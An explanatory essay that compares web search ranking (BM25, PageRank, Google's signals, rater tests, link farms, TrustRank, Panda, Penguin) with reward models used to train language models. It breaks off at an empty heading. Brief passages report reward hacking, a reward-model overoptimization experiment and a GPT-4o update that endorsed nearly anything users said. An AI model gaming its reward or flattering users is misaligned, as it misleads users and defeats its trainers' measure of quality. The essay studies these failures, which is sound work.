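# What web search ranking teaches about hand-tuned and learned reward features

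## What do a search ranker and a reward model have in common?

A web search engine and a reward model both score text. The search engine scores web pages so that it can list the best ones first. The reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can favor the better ones. Neither can measure quality directly, so both estimate it from things that software can detect, such as how often a page repeats the searcher's words, or how closely an answer resembles answers that people preferred in the past.

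Both scores can also be gamed, which means raised without raising the quality they stand for. A high place in the search results brings a website visitors and often money, so site owners change their pages, and the links to them, to rank higher. This is called search engine optimization, or SEO. Some of it improves the pages, and some of it is gaming. A language model earns nothing from a high score, but its training procedure strengthens whatever produced one, which can have much the same effect. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for gaming by a model during training.

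Search engineers have dealt with attempts to game rankings since the 1990s, while reward models for chatbots came into wide use only in the 2020s. If the two problems are alike, people who design rewards should be able to learn from the search engineers' experience.

### How a search engine ranks pages

Google's search engine works in three stages. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and download billions of pages. Other software then analyzes the text, images and video on each page and stores the results in a very large database called an index. Only the last stage happens while the user waits. The engine looks up the pages that match the query and returns the ones it rates as most relevant, using what the company describes as "hundreds of factors."

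The ranking function belongs to that last stage. It gives each page a score for a query so that the engine can sort the results. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, described the process in testimony in the US government's antitrust case against the company. As Search Engine Land reported, core algorithms first cut the matches down to several hundred documents and give them initial scores, and Google then sorts the scores. A page's position therefore depends on how its score compares with the others, and a page with a high score still lands on the second page of results if a dozen others score higher.

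### How a reward model trains a policy

A language model samples each piece of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model to give high-reward answers more often. The model being trained is called the policy.

In each round, the policy writes several answers to a new prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 per prompt. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

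*WorldPM* (2025) describes one common version, in which the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Say four answers score 3, 3, 5 and 5. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two come out at −1 and the last two at +1. Training makes the policy less likely to produce the first two answers and more likely to produce the last two. Scores of 103, 103, 105 and 105 would have the same effect. An answer's score matters only relative to the others in its group, much as a page's score matters relative to those of other pages, although here the margin counts as well as the order.

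The full objective has a second term:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, and E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward for its answers y to prompts x. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this training. β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

That leaves the question of where r comes from. People could score every answer themselves, but this is expensive and their scores are inconsistent. The usual solution, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is to show people two answers at a time, ask which is better, and train a second language model to predict their choices. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on the subject, derives the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

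P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the gap between rewards enters the formula, so the absolute level of a reward means nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls the learned reward a "surrogate objective", meaning that the policy trains against an estimate of what people want, inferred from their choices between pairs.

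### Features, detectors and weights

A feature, which Google calls a signal, is one measured property that enters the score. A detector is the procedure that measures how strongly the feature is present, and a weight is how much the feature counts in the total.

Manning and Nayak (2017), in *Lecture 14*, of a Stanford course on information retrieval, give about the smallest example possible:

Score = aα + bω + c

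The first feature, α, is the similarity between the words of the page and the words of the query. The second, ω, is the length of the shortest stretch of text that contains every query word, so a small ω means the query words are close together. The calculations that produce α and ω are the detectors, and a and b are the weights. With the illustrative values a = 100, b = −1 and c = 0, a page with α = 0.05 and ω = 2 scores 3. Another page with α = 0.04 and ω = 5 scores −1 and ranks below it.

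The weights 100 and −1 are hand-tuned if an engineer picked them after looking at some results, and learned if an algorithm found them by fitting the formula to pages that people had already marked as relevant or irrelevant. The features and detectors are the same either way. Calling a whole system "hand-tuned" or "learned" tends to mislead, because some parts can be hand-tuned and others learned.

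| System | Feature list | Detectors | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s keyword ranker | Hand-tuned | Hand-tuned | Hand-tuned |
| Learned ranker over hand-made features | Hand-tuned | Mostly hand-tuned | Learned |
| Opaque scalar reward model | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Rubric scored by a judge | Written out in words | Learned | Hand-tuned, or left to the judge |

The keyword ranker had very few features. Manning and Nayak list how often the query's words occur on the page, how rare those words are across the collection, and how long the page is. With so few features, people set the weights by hand, and the two lecturers assigned this task to their students. BM25, a formula for scoring word matches, is a ranker of this kind, and PageRank later added a score for links.

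By 2008 Google was using more than 200 signals, according to a newspaper report that Manning and Nayak cite. Their own examples of web features include the number of images on a page, its loading speed, and whether its address contains a tilde. Hundreds of features are hard to balance by hand, so people began using algorithms to set the weights but kept inventing the features themselves.

Google's practice is even more mixed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of interview notes from the antitrust case, engineers hand-craft almost every signal. For each one, they use a curve, often S-shaped, to turn a raw measurement into a signal value. Sometimes they look at the data and pick the midpoint of the curve's rise themselves, but for most signals they use a regression to fit the curve to data. So a person can choose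 a feature while a statistical procedure tunes its detector.

The opaque reward model is at the other end. Lambert's version takes the long list of numbers that makes up a language model's internal activity at the end of an answer and combines them into one score, with a learned weight for each. Formally, it has features and weights like everything else in the table, but nobody chose or named the features.

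A rubric gives the reward named features again. It is a list of written criteria with weights, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science. Each item had one of four labels, and the researchers set the labels' weights by hand: 1.0 for "Essential," 0.7 for "Important," 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall," a common error that the answer should avoid. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If a rubric has one item of each kind, an answer that misses only the "Important" item gets 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76.

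This system is less hand-made than it looks. Language models wrote the criteria from reference answers and chose the label for each. The detector is asked its question in plain English, but it is a large neural network whose reasons nobody can fully inspect. In a second version, which gave the best results overall, the judge saw all the criteria and labels at once and returned a single rating from 1 to 10, so the weighting also happened inside the judge.

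### Goodhart's law

A score that tracks quality well now can stop tracking it later. The standard explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

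Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, illustrates the law with a search engine for omelet recipes. The user wants a page with a tasty recipe (V). That is hard for a computer to measure, so the engine uses a proxy (U), the number of times the page contains the word "omelet." This works at first. A few pages turn up only because they quote the proverb about breaking eggs, but most pages that mention omelets a lot are about omelets. Then the engine becomes popular, and people selling unrelated products start pasting "omelet omelet omelet" into their sales pages.

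The same formula now scores a different set of pages. U and V were correlated on pages that people wrote for ordinary reasons, none of which called for repeating the word forty times in a row. Among all the pages that someone *could* write, the ones with the highest U are not recipes.

Some of the damage would happen even without spammers. The proxy score U equals V + D, where V is a page's quality and D is the proxy's error. Picking the pages with the highest U selects for both high V and high D. If V and D are independent and normally distributed around zero, V's expected share of U is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, a page that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance of the quality, a page that scores 11 has an expected quality of only 1. The proxy is still somewhat useful, because that page is expected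 to be better than average. Spammers remove even this advantage, because they seek large D on purpose and don't need to supply any V.

Reward models show the same pattern, and researchers can measure it there. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model stood in for true human preferences. The researchers trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies only, and then scored the policies with both. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. With larger proxies, the peak came later and the decline was more gradual. Because the experiment used a model in place of people, the curves for real human preferences may look somewhat different.

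Something similar happened publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other reward signals during training. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users in the trial preferred it, though expert testers thought that something "felt off."

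### Who plays which part

Search ranking and reward modeling are best compared role by role. The ranking function corresponds to the reward model, the query to the prompt, and the page to the answer. The site owner corresponds to the policy, since both produce the text and change it in response to the score. The search engine's staff, who choose and repair its features, correspond to the reward designer.

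Human raters do nearly the same work for search rankers and reward models. Google has said it has more than 10,000 search quality raters, who all follow public guidelines of more than 170 pages. They often judge which of two sets of results serves a query better, one from the current engine and one from a version with a proposed change. Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*.

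The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found, in its remedies opinion in the Google antitrust case, that Google's RankEmbed ranking models rely on search logs and scores from human raters. Google maintains that ratings do not directly affect how a page ranks, which would make its raters more like examiners than like the people whose choices train a reward model. The two accounts are compatible if Google means only that a rating does not move the particular page a rater looked at. Ratings can still shape the model that ranks every page, much as preference data shapes a reward model.

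*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lines up the two fields differently. It also matches the prompt to the query and the answer to the document, but it treats the language model as the retriever, the part of a search engine that gathers candidates, and the reward model as the reranker that sorts them. Its training method, built on ideas from search, raised scores on AlpacaEval2, a chatbot benchmark, by an average of 38.9% in relative terms. But this mapping leaves out the site owner, who matters most for questions about gaming. Its documents are all the answers a model could give, and nobody alters them to rank higher.

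The shared arithmetic does not prove that a policy behaves like a site owner, which remains a hypothesis. The two differ in that a site owner is a person running a business and a policy is a set of parameters that an algorithm adjusts. We can test the hypothesis by checking whether policies exploit the same kinds of features that site owners did, and whether the repairs that worked in search also work in training.

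## How did hand-weighted ranking work?

Two of the best-known hand-weighted scores are BM25, for word matches, and PageRank, for links. Google traditionally used a BM25-style approach, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), another set of interview notes from the antitrust case. PageRank is still one of the inputs to Google's measure of page quality.

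### BM25

BM25 comes from Okapi, an experimental search system that researchers built at City University in London. It scores the page on each word of the query and adds up the results:

score = Σ IDF · f / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L / L_avg))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the length of the page, and L_avg is the average length of all pages. The constants k and b are settings that people choose. IDF measures how rare the word is:

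IDF = ln( (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

N is the number of pages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word that occurs on 1,000 of them has an IDF of 6.9, a word that occurs on 100,000 has an IDF of 2.2, and a word that occurs on half of them has an IDF of zero. The ranking for "best omelet" therefore depends much more on "omelet" than on "best."

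The fraction after IDF limits how much repetition adds to the score. On a page of average length, with k set to 1.2, it is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten. It never reaches 1, a property known as saturation. Forty occurrences give 0.97, only about 9% more than ten. Some older formulas multiplied IDF by f itself, so forty occurrences counted four times as much as ten, and a sales page could keep raising its score by repeating "omelet".

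The designers based saturation on the assumptions that a page either is or isn't about a given word, and that writers use the word more often when it is. One mention is weak evidence, several are strong evidence, and after ten, little doubt remains. The exact curve implied by this theory depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly, so the designers used a simple fraction with roughly the same shape.

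The rest of the formula corrects for length. Word counts should shrink in proportion to a page's length if the page is long because its author is wordy, but not if it is long because it covers more material. The constant b sets the compromise, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). With b at 0.75, two mentions are worth 0.63 on a page of average length and 0.49 on one twice as long.

People set k and b by trying different values on queries whose results someone has already judged, because the theory doesn't supply them. Values of k between 1.2 and 2, and of b between 0.5 and 0.8, usually work well.

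### PageRank

BM25 looks only at the page, and the page's owner controls what is on it. PageRank, which Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford, uses links from other pages. Imagine a surfer who clicks links at random forever. At each step, the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends on it:

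PR(p) = (1 − d) / N + d · Σ PR(q) / C(q)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and C(q) is the number of links on q. Each page's value depends on the values of other pages, so the software starts with equal values and recalculates until they settle.

In a web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The values settle at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, so counting links would rank them equally. A's value is higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest value and links nowhere else, while B's link comes from A, which splits its value between B and C.

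Because PageRank ignores the query, a search engine can calculate it in advance and use it before scoring starts. For every word, the index holds a list of the pages that contain it, and some lists are too long to read to the end while a user waits. Google therefore sorts the lists to put likely good pages first, and it has used PageRank for this in the past, as Nayak testified in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). A page far down such a list might never get a full score.

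Links also contain words, known as anchor text, which usually describe the page the link leads to. Nayak called anchor text "a very valuable clue" to what that page is relevant to, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023).

Google's current PageRank differs somewhat from the original random-surfer model. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes on Hyung-Jin Kim, the engineer mentioned earlier, describe it as a feature relating to a page's distance from a known good source.

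### Setting the weights

When a ranker adds up weighted features, changing one weight can reverse the order of two pages. Suppose a search for laptop reviews finds two pages. Page A is a widely linked review from last year, and page B was published this week. The ranker gives each page a value between 0 and 1 on three features, and an engineer has set the weights at 5 for word match, 3 for links and 1 for freshness.

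| Page | Word match | Links | Freshness | Score with freshness weight 1 | Score with freshness weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

With the original weights, A scores 4.0 + 2.7 + 0.2 = 6.9 and B scores 4.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 6.6. Raising the freshness weight from 1 to 2 adds 0.2 to A and 0.9 to B, which puts B ahead. The two scores are equal at a weight of about 1.43.

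The new order is probably better for laptop reviews, but the same weight now applies to every other query. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that someone planning a Thanksgiving meal may be better off with a turkey recipe from ten years ago than with one from today. Google addressed this with a model called "query deserves freshness," which estimates when users want new information. In effect, it lets the weight of freshness vary with the query.

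That model appears in a 2007 *New York Times* article, which Linden (2007) quotes and criticizes in *The perils of tweaking Google by hand*. The article also gives the example of the query "French Revolution," which returned too many pages about that year's French presidential campaign because candidates were talking about policy revolutions. Engineers gave more weight to pages that contained the exact phrase than to pages that contained the two words separately.

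Linden had assumed that Google's ranker set its own weights by constant experiment. He objected that hundreds of hand-made rules start to interact, so an engineer testing a new one can't easily tell whether an older rule now needs adjusting or removing. Google seems to have known about this problem. Udi Manber, who worked on search quality there, told an interviewer that some projects existed only to reduce complexity. If a team spent two months on a simpler piece of the algorithm and it performed no better than the old one, that still counted as "a big win."

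### How Google builds a feature

BM25's fraction is a curve that turns a word count into a score, and it does the same job as the curves that Google's engineers fit to their own measurements. The data for this can include the content and structure of pages, users' clicks, and labels from human raters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes on Kim. The usual S-shaped curve is the sigmoid:

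value = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (x − m)))

Here x is the raw measurement, m is the midpoint, where the value reaches one half, and s is the steepness. For example, suppose x is the number of seconds a user stays on a page before going back to the results, m is 30 and s is 0.1 (invented numbers). A 10-second visit then gets 0.12, a 30-second visit 0.50, a one-minute visit 0.95, and a two-minute visit almost exactly 1. The feature separates a quick exit from a longer visit but hardly distinguishes a long visit from a very long one.

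Google usually finds numbers like m and s by regression, so even a "hand-crafted" feature often has learned parts.

Part of how Google combined features was also learned from data. Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) describe a term-weighting system whose "ranking integration is trained on rating data." Nayak testified that in his first decade at Google, from 2004 to 2014, the team developed its ranking functions by hand but began to learn some of their parameters from data. The team also used decision trees, an older kind of machine learning, before it adopted deep learning in 2015.

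Kim named three features as fundamental: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page), and clicks (based on how long users stayed on the page before returning to the results). Google combines at least these three into a score called topicality, or T*, which estimates how relevant a page is to the query. Engineers worked on T* constantly until about 2020. A separate score, Q*, estimates how trustworthy a page is. It depends mostly on the site and usually stays the same across queries.

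Clicks are harder to use as a ranking signal than words, because users click for reasons other than quality. One early feature compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes on Nayak give the query "currency conversion" as an example of the problem. The first result may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet it gets more clicks because it comes first. A ranker that rewarded those clicks would keep it there. An engineer fixed the feature by taking the link's position into account. Age causes a similar bias, since old pages have had more time to collect clicks than new ones.

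The meaning of a click also depends on the user's location and device. Navboost, Google's main click feature, counts which pages users chose for each query over the past 13 months, and keeps separate counts by location and type of device. An internal newsletter from 2014, which lawyers read out at the trial, gives an example. People who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer wanted the Norton publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. The phone users' favorite results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was no use to people searching from elsewhere.

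Google has more than 100 raw features and groups them into a smaller number of top-level scores. Each top-level score is a linear combination of logarithms:

S = w₁ · log x₁ + w₂ · log x₂ + …

Because of the logarithm, equal percentage increases in a feature add equal amounts to the score. If x₁ were a number of links, with a weight of 2 and natural logarithms, going from 10 to 20 links would add 1.39, and so would going from 1,000 to 2,000. Ten extra links would add only 0.02 to a page that already had 1,000. The logarithm therefore also gives diminishing returns, but unlike BM25's fraction, it has no upper limit.

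Google also designs its features to be monotonic, which means raising a feature's value always moves a page in the same direction. An engineer who sees a bad page ranked too high can therefore look for the feature whose value is too high, without wondering whether a lower value might have ranked the page even higher. If a measurement is a good sign only in moderation, engineers have to allow for that when they define the feature, or add another feature that counts against the page.

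Engineers use a debugging window to see how a particular ranking came about. During his interview, Nayak demonstrated it with the query "james allan umass," after the computer scientist James Allan, who was on the call as an expert. The window first showed how Google had interpreted the query: it had expanded "umass" to "University of Massachusetts," recognized "James" as a first name, and identified "Allen" as a possible spelling of "Allan." A table below listed the ten results, with each page's score on every top-level feature and a total called "Final IR," for information retrieval. Another view compared any two of the results feature by feature, like the table of pages A and B above.

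The 2007 article mentioned a closely guarded internal program called Debug, which was either this tool or an ancestor of it. Amit Singhal, who ran the ranking team, wrote in *Introduction to Google Ranking* (2008) that Google's engineers "understand exactly why a page was ranked the way it was", and gave this as a benefit of keeping the system simple.

### How Google tests a change

A new weight that improves the results for one query can worsen them for many others, so engineers test each change on a large sample of queries. Nayak gave the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia the example of a 15,000-query sample. Human raters judge every result that Google returns for those queries, and Google combines their judgments first for each query and then for the whole sample. This produces the rater score, a number from 0 to 100 that Google calls information satisfaction, or IS.

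The scale is hard to interpret on its own, so Google worked out that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. By that standard, the lead of three to four points that Google measured over Microsoft's Bing is very large.

To test an idea, an engineer runs the same queries through the modified ranker. Raters will already have judged most of the results, perhaps in a different order, so Google can reuse those ratings and send raters only the new results. Each test therefore needs few new ratings. Engineers can run the tests on their own machines with little or no approval, and in one of the years shown at the trial they ran 616,386 of them.

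The second kind of test compares old and new results side by side. It is slower because raters have to judge every pair afresh.

Google then runs experiments on real users, usually starting with 0.1% of them and comparing them with a control group. In another version, the software interleaves results from the old and new rankers in a single list and uses people's clicks to determine which ranker did better.

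Google used all three in 2017 when it considered cutting the click data Navboost used from 18 months to 13. The tests showed no meaningful change in quality, and Google made the cut, which reduced the data it had to process by about a third.

When rater tests and live experiments disagree, Google tends to trust its raters over its users' clicks. Nayak gave clickbait as the reason. A tempting headline attracts clicks to a poor page, so a change that demotes such pages can look like a loss in a live experiment. He said small improvements in page quality often came out "not so great" in live experiments.

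Rater scores have weaknesses too. Raters must guess what the person behind a query wanted, and they may know less about the subject than that person does. The test set is also a small sample, since Google (2008) said that many millions of each day's queries were ones it had never seen before. Because Google also fits some of its features to rater data, a high rater score partly shows that the fitting worked.

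Google looked for outside evidence that the rater score reflects helpfulness. It compared changes in the score with changes in how much people used the search engine, on the theory that people use a helpful tool more. Usage rose roughly linearly with the score over the range the researchers tested. Nayak found this remarkable because users didn't know anything had changed. Usage is only a proxy for helpfulness, but it doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, so the correlation supports the score.

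Most ideas fail these tests. *Google hones search edge to stay sharp* (Chapman, 2011) reported that Google tested "many more than" 6,000 changes in 2010 and adopted about 500, a success rate of at most one in twelve. The number adopted matches the pace Singhal gave in 2008, about ten ranking changes a week.

Google's counts were much larger by 2023, with 719,326 search quality tests, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches. That is about 150 quality tests for each launch, but an engineer may test one idea many times with slightly different settings, so the ratio doesn't show how many ideas failed. The 2010 figure counts proposed changes rather than tests.

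None of these tests can show how site owners will respond to a change. Like the sellers in the omelet example, they can write new pages to suit the new formula, and a test on 15,000 queries can't include pages that haven't been written yet.

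## How did websites game the features?

A site owner who wants a higher ranking can improve the page, or can work out what the ranker measures and supply more of it. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 survey by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page a better score than its true value deserves. It divides the techniques into boosting, which raises the score by changing words or links, and hiding, which doesn't change the score but keeps visitors and search engine staff from noticing the boosting. Using three samples from 2002 and 2003, the survey estimates that 10 to 15% of web content was spam.

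### Words

The oldest ranking features measure how often the query's words appear on a page and where. These features are easy to raise by adding words. Spammers put extra words in the page's body, title, web address and meta tags (labels in the page's code that browsers don't display), and in the text of links pointing to the page.

The simplest method is to repeat one word many times. Another is to put thousands of unrelated words on a page, sometimes a whole dictionary, so that it matches many different queries. BM25's saturation limits the gain from repetition, and its length correction lowers the score of such a long page. But a page with a low score can still rank near the top if the query is rare and only a couple of other pages match. When engines began filtering out plain repetition, spammers copied news articles and scattered their own terms through them, or combined sentences from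 several sources.

All of this looks odd to a visitor, so spammers hid it. Matt Cutts, who ran Google's webspam team, told WNYC Studios that a pornographic page might contain the word "cartoons" in white text on a white background, which a computer can read but a person can't. In a more elaborate trick called cloaking, the web server recognizes a search engine's crawler and sends it a different page from the one people get. A third method uses a script, which crawlers of the time didn't run, to forward visitors to another page as soon as the first one loads.

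By 2005, search engines gave meta tags low priority or ignored them because spammers had abused them so heavily. They couldn't do the same with body text, since a ranker can hardly determine a page's topic without using its words. Links looked safer because most of the links to a page are on sites that its owner doesn't control.

### Links

A link farm gets around this by creating the other sites too. In the best design that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe, every page in the farm links to one target page, the target links back to all of them, and no page links outside the farm.

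The PageRank formula shows why this works even when nobody outside the farm links to the target or the farm pages. If a page with no incoming links scores one unit and d is 0.85, as usual, then 100 such pages that each link only to the target give it a score of 1 + 0.85 × 100 = 86. If the target also links back to all 100, the scores settle at about 310 for the target and 3.6 for each farm page, because most of the score that the target passes to the farm pages returns to it. With these links back, ten farm pages would give the target about 34, and a thousand would give it about 3,070.

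A link from outside helps even more. Suppose the spammer with the 100-page farm posts a link in a comment on a blog page that scores 1,000 and has 20 outgoing links. The link passes on 0.85 × 1,000 / 20 = 42.5 units, and the loop inside the farm multiplies that by 3.6. The target's score rises from 310 to 463, so one comment adds about half as much as the whole farm.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list several ways to get such links. Spammers posted on blogs and message boards, added their sites to web directories, traded links with each other, and bought expired domain names that other sites still linked to. Some set up a "honey pot," a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to their spam pages. People linked to the useful pages, and the hidden links passed the resulting score on to the spam pages.

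Blog comments were especially easy to spam, because a simple program could post them on random blogs. In early 2005 Google, Yahoo and MSN Search agreed on a tag called "nofollow," which a blog's software can attach to links in comments so that search engines don't count them. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel (2005), in *Blocking Blog Spam with Language Model Disagreement*, pointed out that many bloggers disliked the tag, partly because it harmed the linking between blogs. Yahoo's search blog, which had announced the tag, wasn't using it yet. Mishne and his colleagues proposed comparing the vocabulary of the blog post, the comment and the page that the comment linked to, since a casino's page shares few words with a post about someone's holiday.

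Links can also change the ranking of a page that the spammer doesn't own. In the best-known "Google bomb," bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which then ranked first for that phrase. The ranker used anchor text as a description of the page, so a fairly small group of people could change the ranking by coordinating their links. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to counter such campaigns.

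### TrustRank

PageRank gives every page a small starting score, and a link farm collects these scores and passes them to its target. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) removed this source. They observed that good pages seldom link to spam, though spam often links to good pages, so an algorithm can find more good pages by following links from some that experts have identified by hand.

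The score is PageRank with one change:

TR(p) = (1 − d) · s(p) + d · Σ TR(q) / C(q)

In PageRank, every page gets an equal share of the starting score. Here the starting score is divided among the trusted pages, called seeds, and s(p) is zero for every other page. Trust then flows along links, shrinking by a factor of d at each step because a page further from the seeds is less certain to be good. Each page also splits its trust among its links, on the theory that people choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them.

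The researchers illustrate this with a web of seven pages, of which pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. An expert checks pages 2, 4 and 5 and approves 2 and 4, so each of those starts with half the trust. After 20 rounds of calculation the scores are:

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual quality | Good | Good | Good | Good | Spam | Spam | Spam |
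| TrustRank | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The method makes two mistakes here. Page 1 is good but scores zero, because no page links to it. Page 5 is spam but scores slightly more than page 3, because page 4 was tricked into linking to it. The expert had looked at page 5 and rejected it, but the algorithm uses only the expert's approvals.

In the link farm above, the target's score falls from 310 to zero, and adding another thousand pages doesn't raise it. The spammer now needs at least one link that can be traced back to a seed.

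The researchers then tried TrustRank on the index of AltaVista, a major search engine at the time, whose pages they grouped into about 31 million sites. To choose the seeds, they ran PageRank backwards, which finds sites whose links lead to many others. The top of this list was full of spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped any that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organization such as a government body, a university or a company.

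To test the result, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total score. They sampled 50 sites from each bucket. Of the 748 sites they could classify, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank bucket and about half of those in the ninth and tenth. When they sorted by TrustRank, the top five buckets had virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell seven buckets on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were.

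The evaluation's main weakness is that one author judged all the sites, after watching a search company's experts at work. The method also couldn't assess the 13 million sites that had no incoming links, though those ranked low anyway. It probably also favors established sites, since a good new site has no trust until a trusted site links to it.

Kim described Google's current PageRank as a distance from a known good source. This follows the same idea, though it may or may not be the same algorithm.

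### Paid links and J.C. Penney

A link bought on a real website can carry real trust. In February 2011 David Segal reported in *The New York Times* that the department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses," "bedding" and "area rugs." Thousands of pages on unrelated sites linked to Penney's website with anchor text that matched those searches. Penney said it had not authorized the links, and fired its SEO firm.

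Google's staff then demoted the store by hand. It fell from first place to 71st in searches for "Samsonite carry on luggage" in about two hours. According to WNYC Studios, Cutts did the same that month to the retailer Overstock.com, which had reportedly compensated college students for linking to its pages. TrustRank's seeds included university sites, so links that students post there could pass TrustRank's test.

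The Penney case suggests that automatic detection worked poorly. The scheme worked through the Christmas shopping season, in some of the most valuable searches in retail, and a newspaper brought it to Google's attention.

### Content farms and Panda

Content farms gamed search ranking by publishing enough pages to match many queries. Each new page is another chance to match a query, so a company can get a lot of traffic in total from pages that each get very little. The farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic, according to notes of a call with Kim that the U.S. Department of Justice has published. If a visit earns half a cent from advertising (an invented figure), an article recovers its cost after 100 visits.

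The farms chose their topics from popular searches. The Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011) reported that Demand Media, the owner of eHow, produced thousands of articles a day this way. Investors valued the company at more than $1.5 billion when it went public. The articles were mostly on topic and contained the right words, so word features could not catch them. Link features did not work well against them either. Nayak recalled that Google's anchor signal measured a page's quality partly by the number of other pages linking to it, and that engineers had to develop new signals to deal with the farms. Google started a page quality team around 2008 for this purpose.

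One of Google's own improvements made the problem worse. Caffeine, an indexing system launched in 2010, helped make shallow content more visible, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*.

Google launched the Panda update in the United States in February 2011. It lowered the rankings of sites that copied from other sites or offered users little, and raised those of sites with original research, reporting and analysis. It noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011).

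Google has never published the formula. In an interview with *Wired*, Singhal and Cutts said Google had asked raters questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card number. Engineers then looked for measurable properties that separated the sites raters trusted from the rest. Google ran part of the calculation offline and updated the results periodically, so a site that had improved probably had to wait for the next update to recover.

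Google checked Panda against data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen domains that users had blocked most, which was good evidence because Panda hadn't used the data. In April, when Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language users, it also began using some data on blocked sites in its ranking. The new signals affected about 2% of US queries. Using the blocking data may have improved the results, but it made users' blocks less useful as an independent test. Panda reached most other languages in August and typically changed 6 to 9% of queries there, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

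Panda also hurt some sites that weren't content farms. Poynter (2011) described an NPR report on a large furniture seller that lost rankings, apparently because its product descriptions were generic and also appeared on other sites. Shops often reuse such descriptions, and shoppers may not mind. Some retailers responded by ordering quick, cheap text to make their pages look distinctive, which created a new market for the kind of writing Panda was meant to demote.

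### Penguin

While Panda measured the quality of a site's content, the Penguin update of April 2012 targeted sites that broke Google's rules, especially through keyword stuffing and link schemes. According to Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Penguin noticeably affected about 3.1% of English queries, about 3% of queries in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common.

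Cutts, who wrote the announcement, declined to name the signals because spammers would use them. He did show one site with unusual linking patterns. Software had rewritten its text until it barely made sense, and the links in the text were unrelated to its subject. He also said that many affected sites might not look like spam without deep analysis. That may well have been true, but it also meant that an owner who lost traffic had no easy way to tell whether Google had made a mistake.

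### Borrowed reputation

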